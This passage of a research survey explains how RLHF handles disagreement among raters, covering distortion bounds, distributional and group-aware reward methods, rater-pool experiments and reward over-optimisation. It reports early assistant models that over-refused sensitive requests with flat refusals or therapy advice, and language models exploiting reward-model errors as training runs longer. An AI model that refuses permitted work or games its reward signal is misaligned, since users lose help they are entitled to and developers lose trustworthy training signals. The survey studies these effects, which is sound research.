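Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far this noise can help. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit that any trained model could achieve, divided by the average benefit that the method's model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half of what was possible. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula. A parameter s sets how sharply choices follow benefits. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. A person who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

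If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

even with unlimited comparisons. For standard RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is always higher than this number and at most its square. When s is large, it is at least about s, which is twice the minimum.

| Sharpness s | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for standard RLHF, no KL limit |
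|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The more reliably people choose, the worse the guarantee, because a nearly certain choice shows which answer is better but not by how much.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of answers ties overall. With s = 5, about 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 80% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. The other answers also win half of theirs. The special answer's average benefit is 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the comparison results don't distinguish them.

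Standard RLHF can do far worse once the developer limits how far training may move the model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Nearly everyone gets a benefit of 1 from answer C, a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. The starting model almost never gives C, and the KL limit keeps it that way, so training in effect chooses between A and B. But raters see C in almost every comparison, so the scores for A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. With s at 10, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to make B beat C slightly more often than A does. If C appears about 25,000 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, B ends up with the higher score. Training then moves the model towards B, which has an average benefit of 0.0002, rather than A, which has 0.1.

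This case is highly artificial. It requires raters to compare a mix of answers very different from the starting model's, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such losses can occur when the two mixes are the same. The mixes were mostly the same for InstructGPT, since most comparisons involved answers from the model before any reinforcement learning. The result is more relevant to developers who train on comparisons of other models' answers. It also applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to votes from many kinds of users and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

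Nash learning doesn't depend on how often raters see each answer, because it doesn't score answers individually. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. This guarantee is for the worst case, so other methods can do better in some cases. In the example with 60% and 40% of raters, A beats both rivals, so Nash learning would always give A, even if everyone valued their second choice at half their first and B had the higher average benefit.

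### Remedies for anonymous comparisons

Nash learning needs no information about who the raters are, and neither do distributional reward models or preference matching.

The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues take ordinary comparisons and predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the simpler version, the model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that

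P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 1, the model predicts that 76% of raters choose A. If both spreads are 3, it predicts 59%. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Developers fit both versions much as they fit an ordinary reward model.

When each answer has a range of scores, the developer can train cautiously by using the low end as the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. An answer with an average of 2 and a spread of 2 then gets a reward of −2.7, while one with an average of 1 and a spread of 0.5 gets a higher reward of −0.2.

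They tested this on Bai and colleagues' data from Anthropic, in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models didn't receive these instructions, so the hidden context was which instruction the rater had been given. The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

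| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

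The improvement comes from the caution, because without it both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The figures describe only the choices of reward models, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The models did detect the hidden context. In the version with averages and spreads, the answer itself accounted for a 0.53 share of the variation in scores when the model learned from both kinds of data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone.

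Disagreement between two sets of instructions is simpler than a society's conflicts of values. People can't tell from a wide range of scores whether the cause is careless raters, a vague prompt or opposed convictions, so Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people read the answers with the widest ranges. Caution also has a drawback on contested questions. If every direct answer about abortion strongly displeases someone, an evasive answer that nobody hates will probably get the best low-end score. A developer may want evasive answers to jailbreaks, but they are harder to defend when a user has asked for an argument.

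Preference matching, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, deals with collapse instead. It uses an ordinary reward model but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model. The exact solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). In the example where raters split 70% to 30%, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

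Without a term keeping the trained model close to the starting model, the text became incoherent. One sample from the matched version of Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This brought the trained models closer to the reward model's preferences. Their measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29% and 41%. These figures use different values of β, 1 for Llama and 0.1 for OPT. Across the three values they tried, the best version reduced the mismatch by 13–30% for Llama and 19–41% for OPT. In the Llama result that they highlight, answers also became more than twice as long on average and less varied by their measure, although the method is meant to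 preserve variety.

Even perfect matching has drawbacks. If 30% of raters chose B by mistake, the matched model repeats their mistake 30% of the time. If the preferences are real, a collapsed model that always gives A suits 70% of users, while a matched model that gives A 70% of the time, without knowing who is asking, suits 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The minority does better under matching, since its members get their preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never. The matched model would also reflect the range of opinion better when someone asks it for several suggestions in turn. Giving all users their preferred answer every time requires a system that can tell them apart.

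### Remedies that use raters' identities

Recording which judgements came from the same person recovers some of the lost information. In the population where every comparison is a tie, suppose each person compares an answer with two others, choosing independently each time. The special answer wins both comparisons 31% of the time, because the minority chooses it consistently. Any other answer wins both only 25% of the time. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's name or nationality.

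Other methods sort people into groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) begins with a proof that RLHF with a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. It adds that a separate reward model for each group isn't enough if everyone still gets the same language model, since the developer has to decide whom that model should suit. Its answer is an egalitarian rule, under which training maximises

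the lowest expected reward of any group − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The developer doesn't have to label the groups beforehand. An expectation-maximisation algorithm finds them by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's comparisons, refitting the reward models, and repeating.

Suppose two groups each get a reward of 1 from their own favourite answer, 0 from the other group's, and 0.6 from a compromise. The rule picks the compromise, because then the worse-off group gets 0.6. If there is no compromise, it gives each favourite half the time. It does this even if one group is a hundred times larger than the other, so the outcome depends heavily on how the method groups raters.

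The rule also compares scores between groups, but the zero point of each reward model's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to all of one group's scores makes that group appear better off under every answer. In the example without a compromise, the rule would then stop alternating between the groups' favourites and always give the other group's favourite. The rule is therefore meaningful only if the developer first decides which outcomes count as equally good for different groups. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also argues that balancing competing groups makes training unstable and that training several reward models makes it expensive.

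Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose explicitly whose judgement counts. Their method classifies examples instead of training a chatbot, and it needs a dataset that records who labelled each example and their characteristics. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual labeller would judge any example.
2. The developer composes a jury by allocating seats to people with chosen characteristics.
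3. For each new example, the system repeatedly draws suitable labellers from the dataset to fill the seats and predicts each one's verdict.
4. It averages the verdicts of each jury and reports the median of those averages.

The composition of the jury can decide the verdict. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. On average, 53% of a 12-person jury with six members from each group would call it unsafe, compared with 42% of a jury with two Black and ten White members. An ordinary majority vote involves the same choice, made implicitly when raters are recruited. The jury's verdicts are still predictions, so a group with few members in the dataset is represented by the model's predictions about a handful of people. A developer who used the verdict as a reward would also still have a single score for everybody.

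Chatbots that people use through an account can give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, as age groups and religions do. Treating every combination of groups separately would leave little data for each, since ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations. Their algorithm keeps one mixture of answers for each group and combines the mixtures for all the groups a user belongs to. The user then makes one comparison, which the algorithm uses to update those mixtures.

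They proved that, given enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee's accuracy depends on how many members of the group supply comparisons, so a group that makes up 2% of users needs about 25 times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up half. The algorithm needs fewer comparisons if it asks about answers it is currently likely to give, about a third as many when there are six possible answers.

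In their test on people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person for training and held out other ratings to measure the benefit. Their method's mean distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. A second, exploratory test used six answers to one question, with ratings written by a language model. Neither test involved training a chatbot, whose possible answers can't be listed in advance. The method also requires knowing each user's groups in both training and use, and it can't help people whose preferences differ from those of every group the developer named.

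In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also published in October, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to adapt to individuals without naming groups. Their system represents each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and, in every comparison, subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user makes some comparisons, and the system gives more weight to the directions that predict that user's choices. It then trains a version of the program on the resulting reward.

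They tested this on control tasks, such as operating a simulated kitchen robot, where each simulated user wanted one job done, such as opening the microwave. They compared it with an ordinary single reward and with variational preference learning, an earlier method that infers a hidden variable for each rater and needs to know which rater made each choice. The table shows the share of new choices each method predicted correctly and, after the slash, how often the trained robot did the job the user wanted.

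| Possible jobs | Single reward | Variational preference learning | Kalra and colleagues, raters unknown | Kalra and colleagues, raters known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% / 27% | 50% / 36% | 90% / 33% | 100% / 83% |
| 3 | 53% / 18% | 51% / 13% | 83% / 24% | 84% / 80% |
| 4 | 55% / 0% | 52% / 10% | 72% / 5% | 78% / 66% |

With two jobs, the single reward predicted choices no better than chance, because it had learned from users who wanted opposite things. Without rater identities, Kalra and colleagues' system predicted choices well, but its robots did little better than the others and often failed. With identities and four jobs, it predicted choices only slightly better, 78% compared with 72%, but the robot did the right job 66% of the time instead of 5%. A reward can therefore predict a user's choices fairly accurately and still be a poor target for training. The users were simulated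 and wanted simple things, so these gaps may not carry over to chatbots. The system also needs the number of directions to be set in advance.

The methods ask for different kinds of information, and most need less than a rater's name.

| Method | Needed about raters | Needed about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, distributional reward models, preference matching | Nothing | Nothing |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which judgements came from the same person | Nothing |
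| Jury learning | Which judgements came from the same person, and that person's characteristics | Nothing |
| Brodkey and colleagues | Group membership | Group membership |
| Variational preference learning | Which judgements came from the same person | A fixed number of comparisons |
| Kalra and colleagues | Optional, but results were much better when the same person's judgements were linked | Any number of comparisons |

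A numbered code for each rater would be enough for MaxMin-RLHF, variational preference learning and Kalra and colleagues' system. A developer who removes these codes to protect privacy can't use these methods, and can't later work out which judgements came from the same person.

Personalised models can leave a conflict unresolved when an answer affects someone other than the user. If one person wants help writing a message to harass a neighbour, the neighbour's preference matters too, and a model that has learned only the user's wishes ignores it. Personalisation can also encourage sycophancy, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they put a user profile before the question. A developer still has to decide which questions users may settle for themselves and set a common rule for the rest.

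## Whether changing the raters changes the model

Recruiting a more varied pool of raters is worth the cost only if their judgements lead to a different model. Researchers can test this by training copies of the same model on different raters' judgements. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them after training comes from the raters or from chance. The test needs preference data that records who each rater was, and few public datasets include this.

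### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected their own data from people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They excluded about a quarter for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating throughout, which left 1,095 people.

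The prompts all concerned gender and came from existing tests for bias and harmful content. One was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A model without safety training wrote the answers, and it was often told to reply as someone who votes Republican, believes in patriarchy, is empathetic or wants to promote equality. Participants therefore saw answers that took different sides, a variety that Zhang and colleagues found missing from most sets of model answers.

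Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings on any one quality differed 85% of the time, though that counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

Ali and colleagues then estimated how each trait shifted the ratings with the other traits held constant. Seven of the 70 effects were statistically significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or lower. Chance alone would produce fewer than one at that level on average. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no clear difference to the ratings of any of the five qualities.

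The paper reports that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If women called an answer toxic half the time, men would do so 45% of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points. The table converts the other differences in the same way.

| Groups | Quality | Odds ratio | If the second group says yes 50% of the time, the first says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
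| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then gave each of the fine-tuned models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

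Averaged across the seven models, training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. Liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives', and White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. A gap of 0.049 means GPT-4o mini judged about five more answers in 100 to be emotionally aware. All three gaps were statistically significant. In each case, GPT-4o mini gave better scores to the models trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more severely.

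### What the gaps between the models mean

The paper's evidence shows that the models trained on liberal, White and female feedback differ from the others, but not that they are improvements, as the paper describes them. Black participants saw emotional awareness in answers more often than White participants did. If they recognise it in forms that GPT-4o mini doesn't detect, a model trained on their ratings could suit them better and still get a lower score from it. Testing this would have required people from each group to judge the finished models.

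The researchers also fixed the goal before anyone rated an answer. The training always treated the less toxic of two answers as the better one, and nobody asked participants which they would rather receive. In one example, a user asks about a man who killed a little girl, and the model describes how he should be tortured. A participant could find that answer toxic and still think some anger appropriate. The experiment therefore measures how strongly each group's ratings push a model towards the researchers' goal, not what each group would want from a model.

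Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) offer some further reassurance in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They had GPT-4o mini and two other models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness in four datasets, then compared the labels with those of individual people. When people were grouped by gender, race or education, the models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than another, and the favoured group changed between datasets. The models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and more with non-White annotators in one toxicity dataset. But a bias of that size in the judge is about as large as the gaps Ali and colleagues measured,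 and Brown and colleagues didn't test emotional awareness or political views.

The small amount of data is another weakness. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison between Black and White feedback rests on at most 690 ratings from each group. DPO also needs two answers to the same prompt, but each participant saw five answers drawn at random from about 1,760. Assuming no prompt had more than five answers in the pool, only about 2% of participants would have seen two answers to the same prompt. Most training pairs must therefore compare ratings from two different people, so a severe rater and a lenient one can create a "preference" that neither holds.

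Any group of raters would probably have taught the models much of what they learned. All seven models started with their safety training removed. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. It also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. Models that start out rude may learn basic politeness from almost any set of human ratings. The choice of raters may have mattered more for emotional awareness, where the gaps between groups were more than half of the overall effect of 0.083.

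### Did keeping disagreement make the models safer?

Ali and colleagues trained the seven models on all participants' toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and found that keeping every rating lowered toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety and that inclusive methods make models safer.

The supplement notes that requiring full agreement leaves fewer examples to train on. The paper reports equalising the amount of data for the comparisons between groups, but not for this experiment. Readers can work out the approximate amounts from the figures it gives.

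| How the ratings were combined | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One participant's rating per answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | About 260 | −0.039 |

Participants agreed fully on only about 15% of answers, so the method that keeps every rating had roughly 20 times as many labels as the one that requires agreement. The sixfold difference in effect may come largely from the extra labels.

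The three methods in the middle of the table allow a fairer comparison, because each supplies one label per answer. Averaging did 45% better than majority voting. One likely reason is that it retains how strongly the minority felt. Suppose three participants rate one answer 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity and another 2, 2 and 2. The majority rating is the same for both, so the pair gives DPO no preference to train on. The averages are 3 and 2, so the first answer counts as worse. With about three raters and five possible ratings, many answers also had no majority, and the researchers broke those ties at random.

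Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and the researchers describe the two as comparable. But averaging erases the record of who disagreed, just as a majority vote does. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using the strength of people's ratings than for preserving disagreement.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar flaw. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged them into three categories and 0.198 with two. But they made the two-category version by deleting the neutral ratings, so it had fewer ratings as well as fewer categories. Participants also never used the shorter scales and might have answered differently if they had.

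### Drawing raters by lot

A developer can make the pool of raters resemble the population instead of separating groups. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by lot (sortition) from a pool of volunteers. A plain lottery would reproduce the imbalance among the volunteers, so the organisers set quotas and draw only from panels that meet them.

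Many lotteries can satisfy the same quotas. Sana and colleagues used an algorithm called LEXIMIN, which picks the lottery that gives the least likely volunteer the highest possible chance, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. Suppose a pool contains eight graduates and two non-graduates, and a panel of four needs two of each. Both non-graduates are always on the panel, and LEXIMIN gives each graduate a 25% chance.

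Sana and colleagues then used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept all the raters but weighted them by their chance of selection, so that training minimised

(1/k) × the sum over raters of (chance of selection × average penalty on that rater's comparisons)

where k is the size of the panel. In the example, each non-graduate counts four times as much as each graduate, so non-graduates carry half of the total weight instead of a fifth. The formula gives the average of the Hard Panel objective over every panel the lottery could draw. Both methods also count each panel member's or rater's comparisons as one voice, however many that person supplied.

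The raters came from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of conversations with participants from many countries. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, each within 10% of the target share. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. The researchers used DPO to train three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the panels' data. They compared the results with training on all of PRISM and on a subset that PRISM's creators had built to represent the United States.

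They judged the results against a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, in shuffled order. The score in the table is the average number of other models, out of four, that a model beat.

| Training data (8-billion-parameter model) | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Score |
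|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 62% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52% of the time. The smaller models ranked in the same order, and the panels' advantage grew with model size.

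Sana and colleagues attribute the results to the panels' representativeness. But the Soft Panel has the same target as the Hard Panel on average, and it achieved only about a seventh of the Hard Panel's gain over unweighted PRISM. That gain also includes the effect of counting each rater equally, since ordinary training on PRISM gives more weight to people who supplied more comparisons. GPT-5.2, the judge, favored the longer answer in 53.7% of its comparisons, a bias at least as large as the Soft Panel's advantage.

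Something other than representativeness probably explains much of the Hard Panel's lead. All the fine-tuned models received the same number of training updates, so the one trained on the smallest dataset went through it about 20 times, and scores rise with the number of passes. The researchers noticed that the smaller datasets had changed the models more, so they retrained those models with fewer updates. The models still ranked in the same order, and the Hard Panel's lead over unweighted PRISM shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50, but the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers drew only one panel, and their margins of error account for variation in the rankings but not in which raters were drawn. They could separate these explanations by drawing several panels and comparing them with 145 raters picked without quotas.

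The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Of its 145 members, 56 took part in PRISM from the United States and 27 from Britain. A married Protestant retiree from Leeds can count toward the same quotas as one from Ohio without sharing the views on guns or healthcare that the quotas are meant to capture. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

### The opinions that models already hold

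Even a perfectly representative pool of raters starts with a model that has already learned opinions from its training text. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) noted that a model's opinions might be shaped by the internet users who wrote the text, the workers who gave feedback and the designers. They used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to compare models' answers with those of American social groups. Models trained with human feedback tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

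Preference collapse could produce such an extreme figure from a modest majority. With β at 0.1, 61% of raters preferring an approving answer would be enough to move a model from 50% to 99% approval. A model can therefore pick up an opinion from the text, which preference training can strengthen, and the final percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, moved the question to the reward models. Yang gave seven open reward models survey questions with every possible answer, converted each question's scores into percentages, and compared these with how people had answered. The measure is

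alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages / largest possible distance)

The reward models' alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The choice of reward model affected alignment far more than the choice of social group did.

However, the seven models tended to rank groups in a similar order. On 493 of the Pew questions, the correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.67. It was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and lower among ethnic groups (0.30). The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group rarely brought its scores closer to that group's views.

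The raters probably don't explain this shared order. Different teams built the reward models from different preference data, and the developers of one, Starling, used feedback from an AI model. The raters whose education OpenAI and Anthropic recorded in 2022 were mostly graduates, whereas these models best matched less educated groups. Developers usually make a reward model by adapting a language model, and ordinary preference data seldom compares two positions on a question that Pew would ask. The scores for such questions may therefore come largely from the text the language model was first trained on. A researcher could test this by scoring the underlying language models before they learned from any preferences. Yang compared finished reward models with each other.

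The measure may also create part of the ranking. Suppose a group splits 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A reward model that scores all four answers equally gets an alignment of 0.90, while one that puts all its weight on "agree", one of the two most popular answers, gets 0.77. For a group that splits 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the model with equal scores gets only 0.65. Groups with strong, shared opinions would therefore rank low with any model that scores the answers almost equally. In Yang's results, several groups with more extreme politics ranked badly, which fits this explanation.

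So neither study can show how much influence raters have. The experiments by Ali and colleagues and by Sana and colleagues are better suited to that question because their models share a starting point.

### How large a change to expect

The effects on the trained models are small, and the experiment by Ali and colleagues compares more extreme pools than a developer would use. Replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 40% to 50% would lower the score by about 0.0035. Combining ratings by averaging instead of by majority vote lowered it by 0.071, twice as much as the change from all men to all women. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from a better rule for combining ratings than from balancing the pool by gender.

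The experiments average results over thousands of answers, so they can't show whether a different pool of raters would change a model's behaviour on the few subjects that sharply divide groups, as the lynching tree conversation did in the DICES data. Those subjects are the strongest reason to widen the pool, but a developer would need to test them separately.

Group averages also hide disagreement within each group. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for toxicity ratings among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men.

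Knowing a rater's group may tell us little about their ratings. In the earlier example, where 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, a randomly chosen woman and man would disagree half of the time, as would two randomly chosen women. Similarly, Brown and colleagues found across their four datasets that how much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would agree with a given person far better than that person's gender, race or education did. They conclude that models used as annotators don't substantially under-represent particular groups. But they compared only men with everyone else, White people with everyone else, and people with and without a college education, so they could have missed differences between smaller groups. They also didn't test religion or politics.

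On questions with a right answer, changing the raters' demographics made almost no difference to the models' scores. Ali and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Averaged across the seven models, training on women's ratings gave scores 0.8 percentage points higher than training on men's. Conservatives' ratings gave scores 0.1 points higher than liberals', and Black participants' ratings gave scores 0.2 points higher than White participants'. Sampling error can shift one model's score by 1.5 points. The researchers included the test only to show the models' basic ability, and two of the seven scored no better than random guessing, so the test was unlikely to reveal a benefit from changing the raters.

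There is little reason to expect one, since a rater's age or religion doesn't change the answer to a chemistry question.

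## Why the feedback has to be repeated

The experiments that compared rater pools collected judgements once and trained on them once. Developers of assistants collect new judgements repeatedly, because training changes the answers a model writes, and the reward model then has to score answers unlike any the raters saw.

Early in Anthropic's project, many of the models Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Red teamers had picked the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The data therefore contained many bad answers and few skilful replies to harmful requests, so a flat refusal was probably enough to earn a very high score.

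To find out when a reward model's score stops being trustworthy, researchers split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the score used in training rose above the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors in that reward model. The test misses any error that the two reward models share, and both had learned from the same group of raters.

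### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project took the place of the raters, and its score counted as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which followed

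R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the true reward, measured from the starting model's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start, even though the small reward model's score is still rising. Larger reward models have a smaller β. With β at 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5.

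Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the score, which lowers α. If the noise varies as much as real quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better. This noise wastes effort but never makes harder training harmful. The second kind, which they mainly blame for the decline, raises β. It occurs when the reward model relies on patterns that hold among the answers it learned from but fail elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length, and training keeps lengthening answers after the extra words have stopped helping.

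Developers use the KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, but in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The law is a curve fitted to data, and its main weakness is that a large reward model took the place of human raters. That model's judgements were treated as correct by definition, so the law covers the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from, but not the gap between those judgements and what people would want if they noticed every flaw.

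Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers used in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

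### Why more of the same data isn't enough

A developer could try to postpone the decline by collecting more comparisons before training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much that can achieve in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

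K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing K raises the limit until K reaches roughly log(pM). After that, only more comparisons raise it, and only slowly. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons give a limit of 3.6σ and 3 million give 4.2σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by about 17%.

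They tested the shape of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

The proof assumes that the developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Repeated rounds break this assumption by design, because raters in the second round compare answers that the first round's judgements helped to produce. The slow growth therefore applies to collecting more comparisons of one model's answers, and new rounds may do better.

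Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a related limit. A reward model that is too simple to capture people's preferences exactly fits them best on the answers that are common in its data, which come from the starting model. Even with unlimited comparisons of those answers, the reward model can be wrong about the answers the model gives after training.

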